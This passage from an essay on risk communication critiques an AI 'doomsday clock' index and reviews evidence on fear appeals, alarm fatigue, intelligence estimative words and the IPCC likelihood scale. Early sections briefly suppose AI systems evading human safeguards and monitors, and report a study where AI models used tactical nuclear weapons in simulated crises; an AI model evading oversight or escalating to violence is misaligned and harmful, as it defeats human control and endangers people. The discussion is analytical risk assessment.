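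Weights matter whenever the parts of an index move in different directions. Suppose a team scores each of IMD's dimensions from 0 to 10 and takes a weighted average, with 0 at 11 pm and 10 at midnight, so each point of the average is worth six minutes. Suppose also that over six months, AI models get better at reasoning and act more independently, but governments remove AI from power grids and weapons, so the score for execution (acting on the physical world) falls.

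| | Sophistication | Autonomy | Execution | Time with equal weights | Time if execution counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 5 | 5 | 28 minutes | 28.5 minutes |
| After | 8 | 6 | 3 | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |

The same six scores move the hand two minutes closer under one set of weights and a minute and a half further away under the other. If sophistication and autonomy share the remaining weight equally, the hand changes direction once the weight on execution exceeds three sevenths, or about 43%. Measuring AI can't determine whether the right weight is 40% or 45%, because that depends on how one thinks a disaster would happen.

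Averaging the scores may be the wrong operation, because IMD argues in its FAQ that even a highly sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans. Scores of 9, 9 and 0 still average 6 out of 10. Multiplying the scores would fit IMD's argument better, because a zero on any dimension makes the product zero. In the invented example, the product goes from 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 to 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, so the danger score falls even though all three dimensions count equally. Publishing the weights and the formula would let readers see which choices moved the clock's hand, though it wouldn't make those choices right.

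### Why more capable doesn't mean more likely

The dimensions of IMD's clock mostly track what AI can do. For the kind of catastrophe the clock is about, a system must be able to cause it, act in a way that would cause it, and get past human safeguards. Suppose the chance of the first is 10%, the chance of the second given the first is 30%, and the chance of the third given both is 50%. The overall probability is then 1.5%. If the first chance doubles to 20% while better monitoring cuts the third to 20%, the overall probability drops to 1.2%.

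Real systems are messier, because a more capable model may be better at evading its monitors but may also help people build better monitors. Capability gains could well raise the risk on balance, but that claim needs an argument, which a list of product launches doesn't provide. IMD's March 2026 update covers four flagship models released in 25 days, Nvidia's chip sales, and job cuts at Amazon and the payments company Block. Mass layoffs would be serious, but they aren't evidence that AI is escaping control. The update also includes a more relevant study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated nuclear crises.

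Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 should already have assumed that models will improve, so the estimate shouldn't change much when they improve about as expected. By the same logic, a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year ought to raise it today. Yet in September 2025 IMD wrote that the hands of its clock were likely to keep moving forward unless safeguards improved. That would be a mistake if the clock showed the probability of catastrophe by a fixed date, but it is sensible if the clock shows distance travelled, which can be expected to grow. The clock makes most sense as a rough gauge of how far AI has come towards a particular set of abilities.

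### Fear, and the belief that one can act

No published experiment appears to have given some people an AI clock reading and others a probability, then compared their beliefs or actions. The closest evidence comes from research, mostly on health, into *fear appeals*, which are messages that describe a threat to get people to act.

According to the leading theory, the extended parallel process model, people first consider how serious a threat is and how exposed they are to it, and then whether they can do anything effective about it. People who feel threatened deal with the danger if they feel capable of doing so, and otherwise deal with their fear. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who respond to a frightening message by persuading themselves that they can text safely.

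*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who received one ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also told people they could do something effective, and about 0.21 when it didn't. It found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired.

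Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) reached a more pessimistic result in *Threatening Communication* by using much stricter criteria for evidence. They included only experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could act, and that measured what people actually did. A stronger threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could act. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this dispute back decades and notes that even public bodies take opposite sides.

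Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of them measured behaviour. In that experiment, people shown a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people shown a flipchart without one.

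An AI clock is a fear appeal that gives most of its readers no way to reduce the threat. It should still have a modest effect if the figures from Tannenbaum and colleagues apply, but it should do little to change behaviour if those from Peters and colleagues do. Both estimates come mainly from threats that people can reduce themselves, for example by getting vaccinated or putting down a phone. No individual can protect themselves from uncontrolled AI in this way. Wade's proposals, such as an international body to audit AI systems, are for governments and companies to carry out. The same clock reading may prompt a minister to act but only depress people who can do nothing about the threat.

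### Warnings that keep coming

*The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (404 Media, 2026) covers the January 2026 setting of the Clock. Its reporter had watched the ritual for a decade and felt "numb and cynical about it". Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy veteran who defends the Clock, told the reporter that a reading so close to midnight might lose its power.

Studies of weather warnings lend some support to such worries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates for tornado warnings. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people. The obvious explanation is that people stopped taking shelter, though the researchers couldn't observe what residents thought when the sirens sounded.

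Anyone can count false tornado warnings because each warning expires. A clock set near midnight has no expiry, so the people who set it can't be proved wrong, but readers may still get tired of it. Researchers know much less about how people respond to an alarm that stays on than about how they respond to alarms that go off and stop.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether giving people probabilities could reduce the harm done by false alarms. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. This makes sense because people who are told that the chance is 10% expect most nights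 to pass without ice, while people who see only a warning may conclude that the warning system is broken. Participants faced the risk of ice repeatedly, so the experiment can't show that the same would hold for a danger that has never happened.

### The Clock and the death rate

Sinclair and Silbersweig's *Apocalypse now?* (2025), published in the *Bulletin*, examined whether the Doomsday Clock's movements correlate with changes in Americans' health. It used death rates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Global Burden of Disease project, according to The Brighter Side's *Surprising link between doomsday clock, mental and physical health*. As the hands moved closer to midnight, deaths from suicide, Alzheimer's disease, accidental injuries, and alcohol and drug use rose, while deaths from cancer, HIV and diabetes fell.

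The second list counts against the idea that the Clock, or the dread it stands for, is making people ill. If existential stress kills through drink and drugs, it would probably harm people with diabetes too. Trends that happened to coincide explain both lists. Since 1991 the hands have moved mostly toward midnight, and over the same decades the US population aged, opioids spread, and treatments for HIV and many cancers improved. Any two quantities with steady trends will correlate, even if they are unrelated. For example, a quantity that grows by the same amount each year for ten years has a correlation of 0.97 with one that grows as the square of the number of years.

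The Clock has also moved only 27 times, which gives researchers few changes to study, and national death rates don't show whether the people who died had ever heard of it. A stronger study would check whether deaths change soon after a move, or whether people who follow the Clock fare differently from similar people who don't. In *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, Smaglik reports that Sinclair describes the work as a first step with inherent limitations. That description is fair, but the article's headline makes a bolder claim.

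### A colour code that the government retired

The United States used a national alarm symbol for nine years and then dropped it. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels of terrorist threat: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The attorney general set the level until 2003, when the secretary of homeland security took over.

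Under Bush's directive, officials were to judge qualitatively whether their information was credible, corroborated, and specific or imminent, and how grave the consequences could be. The directive defined risk as including both the probability of an attack and its gravity, so the public could not tell whether a move to orange meant that an attack had become more likely or that it would be worse.

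The national level started at yellow and never went lower. Officials raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, and later limited their changes to particular places or industries, such as finance or public transport. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. Air travel then stayed at orange until the system ended in 2011, so orange became normal for anyone boarding a plane. Apart from the one use of red, officials used only two of the five levels.

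The alert level did affect the police, who had a plan for responding to an orange alert. Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, found that crime in Washington, DC fell by about 7% on orange days, most clearly around the National Mall, and attributed the fall to extra officers on the streets.

The public mostly didn't act on changes in the US terror alert level alone. In February 2003, soon after the level rose to orange, officials suggested keeping duct tape and plastic sheeting at home in case of a chemical attack. Shops sold out, and the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, had to ask people not to start sealing their doors and windows. People were evidently willing to act once they were told what to do, as fear-appeal research would predict, although what they did was not very useful.

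People also differed in which colour level they thought was in force. Eisenman and colleagues (2009), in *Terrorism-Related Fear and Avoidance Behavior in a Multiethnic Urban Population*, asked residents of Los Angeles County what level the country was at. People with disabilities or mental illness and members of several ethnic minorities tended to name a higher level than other residents, and they worried more about terrorism.

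Suspicion that the warnings were politically motivated further damaged the terror alert system. *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (Willer, 2004) found that Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points in the week after a terror warning. This doesn't show that anyone issued a warning to raise his approval. But Ridge later wrote that two cabinet colleagues had pressed unsuccessfully for a higher alert level just before the 2004 election, and that he had wondered whether their motive was security or politics. Voters couldn't check whether politics had influenced a warning, because the evidence was secret and the criteria were loose.

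Shapiro and Cohen (2007) argued in *Color Bind* that the system failed because it asked people to take costly precautions without telling them why, and had not earned the trust this requires. A task force appointed by the next administration reached a similar view in 2009. It thought the system served police and other institutions better than the public, which had little confidence in it. Its members agreed that the country needed a warning system but split over whether to keep the colours.

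In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System. Officials now issue an alert when they have a credible threat to report. They describe the threat as far as secrecy allows, recommend what people should do, and set an expiry date. The makers of an AI clock could copy all of these changes, which deal with vagueness, helplessness and permanent alarm. An expiry date would force IMD's team to say every few months whether it still stood by its reading. The new alerts still don't include a probability, so they are no easier to score than the old colours.

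### What a symbol can win

Alexandra Bell, who now heads the *Bulletin*, gave a good answer to much of this criticism when she asked 404 Media's reporter whether a plain statement by scientists would have "the same global reach". Cirincione added that others had tried to come up with something better and that none had come close.

The coverage in January 2026 supports them. *The infamous Doomsday Clock is moving closer to midnight* (Ratliff, 2026) explained the new setting to readers of Time Out, a guide to restaurants and nightlife. *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) put the reading at the top of a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers. IMD's clock got Wade into TIME within weeks of its launch. Time Out is unlikely to cover Sandberg's estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war, with its 95% interval. A reader can also repeat "85 seconds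 to midnight" in conversation without having read anything else.

News coverage can lose some of a clock's meaning. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) named unregulated AI and "mirror life" in its headline as threats to humanity, although the *Bulletin*'s board had not said how much of the move was due to either. A clock that copies the Doomsday Clock doesn't gain its reputation, and the attention it gets can turn into mockery. A Gizmodo writer who respected the *Bulletin*'s year-round work on nuclear weapons mocked IMD's Swiss clock and saw nothing comparable behind it.

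Bell and Cirincione may well be right that a symbol reaches more people than a percentage. But their evidence is the Clock's fame and the *Bulletin*'s web traffic, and a 79-year-old brand would have an advantage in any format. IMD could run a fairer test at its next update by sending half of its press list the clock reading and the other half an estimated probability with the same explanation. It could then count the stories each version produced and ask readers a month later what they remembered.

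## Estimative words in intelligence analysis

A word such as "unlikely" refers to a probability, which a clock reading does not, but different readers can take it to mean different probabilities. American intelligence officers learned this in 1951, and agencies in several countries have since tried to fix it by giving each word an official probability range.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, startled the planner, whose staff had assumed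 much lower odds.

Kent then put the question to the board members who had gone over the text together and agreed to its wording. The lowest odds anyone gave were about 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20, though the members had believed they agreed. The estimate was the 29th in the series, so Kent wondered how many of the others the board had agreed to without noticing the same disagreement.

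The invasion did not happen, so a forecast of 20% would have received a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% a score of 0.64, where lower is better. Nobody could say which of these forecasts the board had made.

Ten years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouraging and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

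### Kent's table and the "poets"

After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to match words to odds. They first gave each of 11 phrases a number, but saw that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them. On their second attempt they started from the odds and used only five steps.

| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
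| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

The table has small gaps between 12% and 20% and between 60% and 63%. Kent also didn't follow it exactly. A note to readers in the same essay equates "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", with a chance of one in four.

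"Possible" is not in the table because Kent reserved it for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted writers never to attach an adjective to it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule, and "serious" suggested odds without giving any.

Kent acknowledged a harder problem in a footnote to the essay. If something important has a 30% chance of being true, an analyst who follows the table must call it "improbable", and Kent admitted that readers would probably take this more negatively than the analyst intended. His only remedy was to use more words. The problem is worse for disasters, because a 30% chance of catastrophe is an emergency, but readers may dismiss it if it is called "improbable".

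Some officers liked the table enough to pin it to their walls, and a few wanted it printed inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it. Kent called the most determined opponents "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians". One of the poets accused Kent of giving language a "bogus precision". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a carefully defined meaning however hard the writer works to convey it. Kent accepted this but deplored it.

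Rank also made the list hard to enforce. If the director of central intelligence had just written a phrase into the draft, a junior officer could hardly tell him it wasn't on the list. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and tried to persuade colleagues one by one.

A survey from the same period suggests that Kent's complaint was right about some phrases and not others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for numerical equivalents. For "probably", the most common answer was 75%, and 90% of the analysts gave a figure within 10 points of it. For "serious possibility", only 49% were that close to the most common answer, and the main range of replies was 25% to 95%. Policy officers tended to give lower figures than analysts. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numerical equivalents altogether,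 although some opponents probably did not return the questionnaire.

### Two official scales

American and British analysts now have official scales much like the one Kent abandoned. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to choose from seven terms or a parallel set of synonyms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a seven-step "probability yardstick". The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects analysts in every department to use it.

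| Directive 203 | US range | UK yardstick | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
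| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American ranges share endpoints, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 20% can choose either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, which save analysts from arguing over borderline cases. But an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round, and one who thinks it is exactly 50% has no term to use.

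American and British terms can also give the same judgment a different tone. At 40%, an American analyst should write "unlikely" and a British one "realistic possibility". The British phrase resembles "serious possibility", which caused the trouble in 1951, but it has a published range.

For catastrophes, the lowest step on the scale matters most. The American scale has no term for probabilities below 1%. On the British scale, "remote chance" covers both one in 25 and one in a million, so two analysts could disagree by a factor of 40,000 and use the same term.

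### Likelihood and confidence

Both governments want analysts to state how good their evidence is separately from how likely the event is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a two-candidate election abroad might also say 50%, but one good report could move that estimate to 90%. An official deciding whether to act now or wait for more intelligence needs to know whether new evidence could change the estimate that much.

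British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their sources, how rigorously they have examined them, and how complex and changeable the situation is. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst who writes "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may mean that excellent evidence supports a 40% chance, but a reader may take "high confidence" as strengthening "unlikely" and think of 5%.

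Some of these rules came out of an intelligence failure. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) points out that the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty or confidence, and a 2007 version of Directive 203 put that requirement into practice.

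The confusion continued in January 2017, when US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The assessment included a guide to 14 terms for likelihood, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely to be true, or just as likely but less well supported.

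Keeping the two in separate sentences is a sensible precaution, but that doesn't show it works. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that agencies have taken many of their standards from respected insiders without systematically checking whether those standards work.

### Do readers use the scale?

Researchers have tested the scales themselves more thoroughly. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant.

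The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats. The first group saw only the words. The second could click a link to the Directive 203 table, the third could see a word's official range by hovering over it, and the fourth saw the range in brackets after the word. The main measure was overlap, calculated by dividing the part that a participant's range shared with the official range by the full span of the two. For example, if someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 points out of 19, for a score of 53%.

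| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on holding the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link did little because more than half of those who had it never clicked it, and those who did opened the table for about two of the eight sentences. Publishing a scale is therefore much less effective than printing the range wherever the word appears. The result also weakens the case for putting the table inside the back cover, as supporters of Kent wanted.

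Even when the official range appeared in brackets beside the word, the overlap between readers' ranges and the official one was only 66%. This measure exaggerates the misunderstanding, because a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% scores only 60% despite being entirely within the official 55–80%. The share of readers' best estimates that fell inside the official range, 82%, is a fairer measure.

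Participants agreed less about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 points for the negative terms and 13 for the positive ones. People who warn of disasters mostly need the negative terms. Participants also placed the most extreme terms closer to 50% than the standard does, a tendency called *regressive interpretation*. They placed "likely" further from 50%, with an average best estimate of 73%, above the middle of its official range.

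If the numbers in brackets are enough to convey the probability, the word may be unnecessary. In a later experiment, 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read a fictional intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. They first saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. The report then gave the chance that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, as a word, a numerical range, or both.

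| | Word only | Word and range | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Best estimates inside the official range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Answered exactly 50% | 23% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

Adding the word to the range brought no measurable benefit. When participants saw only the word, their median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had seen the scale moments before. The researchers suspect that some people can't easily turn a likelihood word into a number.

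The report's wording may have exaggerated this result. It described the chance that *half* of the civilians would live or die, and some participants who saw no other number may have answered 50% for that reason. But when the researchers excluded everyone who answered close to 50%, people who saw only the word still gave less extreme estimates than people who saw only the range.

Both experiments tested whether readers understood what the writer meant, not whether the writer was right or whether readers then made better decisions.

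### Scoring the forecasts

Analysts can build up a track record if their likelihood words have agreed numerical values. Barnes, whose Canadian intelligence unit produced the forecasts in the study by Mandel and Barnes, had asked its analysts to put a figure out of ten beside each likelihood word. Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts resisted at first, particularly the idea of percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements. They got used to the figures, and Barnes reported that the figures drew more attention to the judgments.

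The unit's forecasts showed good calibration and discrimination, but the analysts were consistently slightly underconfident. Events they called likely happened somewhat more often than their numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened somewhat less often. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The researchers told Policy Options that an agency could correct the underconfidence by making its forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 85%.

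A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and found the same pattern. Easy topics weren't the main reason for the good results. But the researchers could convert only 2,013 of the forecasts into numbers, so the results cover little more than half of them. The vaguest forecasts might have been much less accurate, but nobody can score them to check.

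When an agency has no agreed numerical values for its estimative words, researchers can ask other people to read each forecast and guess the probability it expresses. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) used this method to compare analysts' reports with a prediction market. The score depends partly on the readers' guesses, which for the 1951 estimate might have been anywhere from 20% to 80%.

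The Canadian results are encouraging, but they come from one unit, and Barnes both introduced the numbers and helped evaluate them. Another agency that adopted the same scale might not be as accurate.

### What rounding costs

A seven-step scale loses some detail, and Friedman and colleagues measured how much this affects accuracy. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the US government sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the range it fell into, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and recalculated the Brier scores.

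They tested three official ways of expressing uncertainty: the seven terms in Directive 203, the three confidence levels, and phrases such as "we judge", which mean only that a claim is more likely true than not. The table shows how much the average scores worsened.

| Forecasters | Seven terms | Three confidence levels | "We judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 12% | 31% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
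| Trained teams | 0.8% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are very large partly because their starting scores were so low that even a small absolute change is a large percentage change. Their median loss from "we judge" was still large, at 142%.

Every group lost accuracy even with the seven terms, as the researchers emphasise, but a loss of 0.7% is tiny and suggests that Directive 203 has enough steps for most people. Replacing a probability with a confidence level or "we judge" loses far more accuracy. Measuring the loss by rounding assumes that every reader knows the scale and thinks of the middle of the range. Wintle's participants mostly didn't, so using words loses more accuracy than rounding does.

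At the ends of the scale, the effect of rounding depended on who was forecasting. When the researchers rounded forecasts to seven equal steps, every forecast up to 14% became about 7%. This made superforecasters' scores on those forecasts a median of 32% worse, but slightly improved ordinary forecasters' scores. When ordinary forecasters said 1% rather than 7%, they generally weren't adding useful information.

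### The case against numbers

Officials usually defend using words instead of numbers by saying that numbers give *false precision*. The UK government gives this reason, noting that most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond the analyst's greater conviction.

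Lowenthal may be right that analysts can't reliably tell 60% from 70%, but confusing them causes a much smaller error than vague words can. If the best estimate is 70% and an analyst writes 60%, the expected Brier score is worse by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. If the best estimate is 20% and the reader takes the analyst's words to mean 80%, as could have happened in 1951, it is worse by (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. An analyst can also give a range. "20–45%" is as precise as "unlikely" on the American scale, and readers don't need to look it up.

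Another worry is that numbers make guesswork look rigorous. The US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2007 that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend", and Barnes's analysts feared the same. The experiments on formats didn't test whether participants thought the figures came from a calculation, so they don't settle this. How officials react to numbers is a separate question from whether readers understand them. A statement of confidence, which both governments already require, is the natural place to say that an estimate rests on judgment.

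Some critics' objection that asking for numbers makes analysts overconfident is fairly weak for short-term political forecasts, at least among people who track their accuracy. The Canadian analysts were underconfident. An analysis of forecasting-tournament data did find overconfidence, but only about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together cut that to 1 point.

Fear of blame may be a stronger motive than either of these. Kent thought writers, perhaps without realising it, look for phrases that free them from responsibility for a judgment. An analyst who writes 20% gives critics a figure to quote if the event happens, whereas "unlikely" is easier to explain away.

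But giving a number may help the analyst. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports two experiments on how credible people find forecasters after learning what happened. When a forecaster had given an event a low probability and it happened anyway, people found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been a number. When the event didn't happen, which is the more common outcome, they found the forecaster more credible if the forecast had been in words. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. Numbers therefore protected forecasters in the case they probably fear most. Vague wording did little to spare the man who wrote the Bay of Pigs report, who was still troubled 16 years later that he hadn't insisted on figures.

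Vague words can also help people persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) describes experiments in which senders reported numerical estimates to other people, including one in which academic researchers reported results to government policymakers. Senders chose their language strategically when they had an incentive to push the audience in one direction. Someone who thinks an event has a 57% chance can call it "probable" without lying, and let the audience imagine 75%. Readers have reason to be suspicious when a campaigner, or a company selling a product, has a numerical estimate but gives only a word.

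### Ordinary events and rare ones

All these records concern ordinary political events, such as elections, economic growth and weapons tests. The tournament forecasts came on average 76 days before the questions closed, so they are a poor guide to skill at forecasting a catastrophe this century.

The Brier score also changes little when a forecast of a rare event is wrong by a large factor. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a reader takes an analyst's word to mean 3%. The expected score gets worse by less than 0.001, but the reader expects 30 times as much harm. Rounding can therefore look harmless across hundreds of ordinary forecasts and still badly mislead someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster.

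Checking forecasts of low probabilities also takes many events. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens.

Under Kent's own rule, an analyst could call such an event "possible" and give no odds. That would be honest if nobody could estimate the risk. But most people who warn about AI think they can say something about the odds, if only that they are above one in a thousand, and "possible" would leave out even that. An official dividing a budget between AI and pandemics would learn only that both disasters could happen.

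## The IPCC likelihood scale and how readers interpret it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, also gives each likelihood word an official probability range. It has detailed rules for when the evidence is too weak to support a likelihood. Psychologists have tested its words on readers in two dozen countries.

### How an author team reaches a phrase

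According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the working group on physical science in the panel's 2007 assessment mostly expressed uncertainty as likelihoods, while the one on impacts mixed likelihoods with confidence levels. The groups' leaders called a meeting in California in July 2010 to agree on a common approach, which became the guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues.

An author team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It also rates the agreement behind the finding as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. No formula sets the confidence level, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different levels, but each has to explain its reasoning in the chapter.

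The team adds a likelihood only if it can support a probability, for example with observations, climate models or a structured survey of experts. What it should report depends on how much it knows:

| What the team knows about a quantity | What it should report |
|---|---|
| Very little, because the processes are poorly understood | Evidence and agreement only |
| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence, if possible |
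| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with the same requirement |

If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two ratings. It should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that it doesn't know.

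When a likelihood term has no confidence level beside it, the team's confidence is high or very high. People who know this rule can infer the team's confidence from the missing label, but few newspaper readers will.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view, become overconfident in it, and stick too closely to earlier figures. One remedy they suggest is for members to write down their own estimates before any discussion. Written estimates would have exposed the disagreement over "serious possibility" in 1951, before Kent's board agreed to the phrase.

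### Ranges inside ranges

The full scale has seven standard terms and three optional ones ("extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely").

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
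| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Many of these ranges lie inside others. "Unlikely" includes all of "very unlikely", which includes all of "exceptionally unlikely". An event with a probability of 0.5% fits all four terms at the bottom of the table.

The ranges on the IPCC scale overlap for a good reason. Suppose a team estimates from the evidence that the chance of an ice sheet collapsing is between 2% and 25%. The team can truthfully call the collapse "unlikely". If the ranges didn't overlap, it might have to pick one and hide part of its uncertainty.

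Many readers probably take "unlikely" to mean a probability above 10%, since the authors could otherwise have written "very unlikely", just as someone who hears that a restaurant is "good" tends to assume it isn't excellent. The guidance partly supports this reading, because authors following it should choose the language that conveys the most information. But authors whose best guess is 3% may choose "unlikely" over "very unlikely" only because they can't rule out 15%.

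### Budescu's experiments

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested the scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Participants read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC authors meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the official table with a click. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

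When people saw only the sentences, about 6% of the ranges they gave for the four main terms fell entirely within the official range. Access to the table raised this to 13.5%. About half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10%. Most people also put some terms in the wrong order, for instance by giving "likely" a higher figure than "very likely". People's estimates for all four terms were too close to 50%.

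The researchers had rewritten four of the sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, and three of these contained confusing double negatives. In one, it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. A reader who lost track could have answered 90% instead of 10%. But double negatives probably weren't the main problem, because the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

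In 2012 Budescu's team reported a similar experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants again interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term (the combined format) brought their interpretations closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart.

The largest study followed in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised it for a panel meeting. Almost 11,000 people gave usable answers about eight sentences from IPCC reports. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the official table with the sentences or the official range beside each term. The table below shows how many estimates fell inside the official range. For comparison, the last column gives the result of picking a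 number between 0 and 100 at random.

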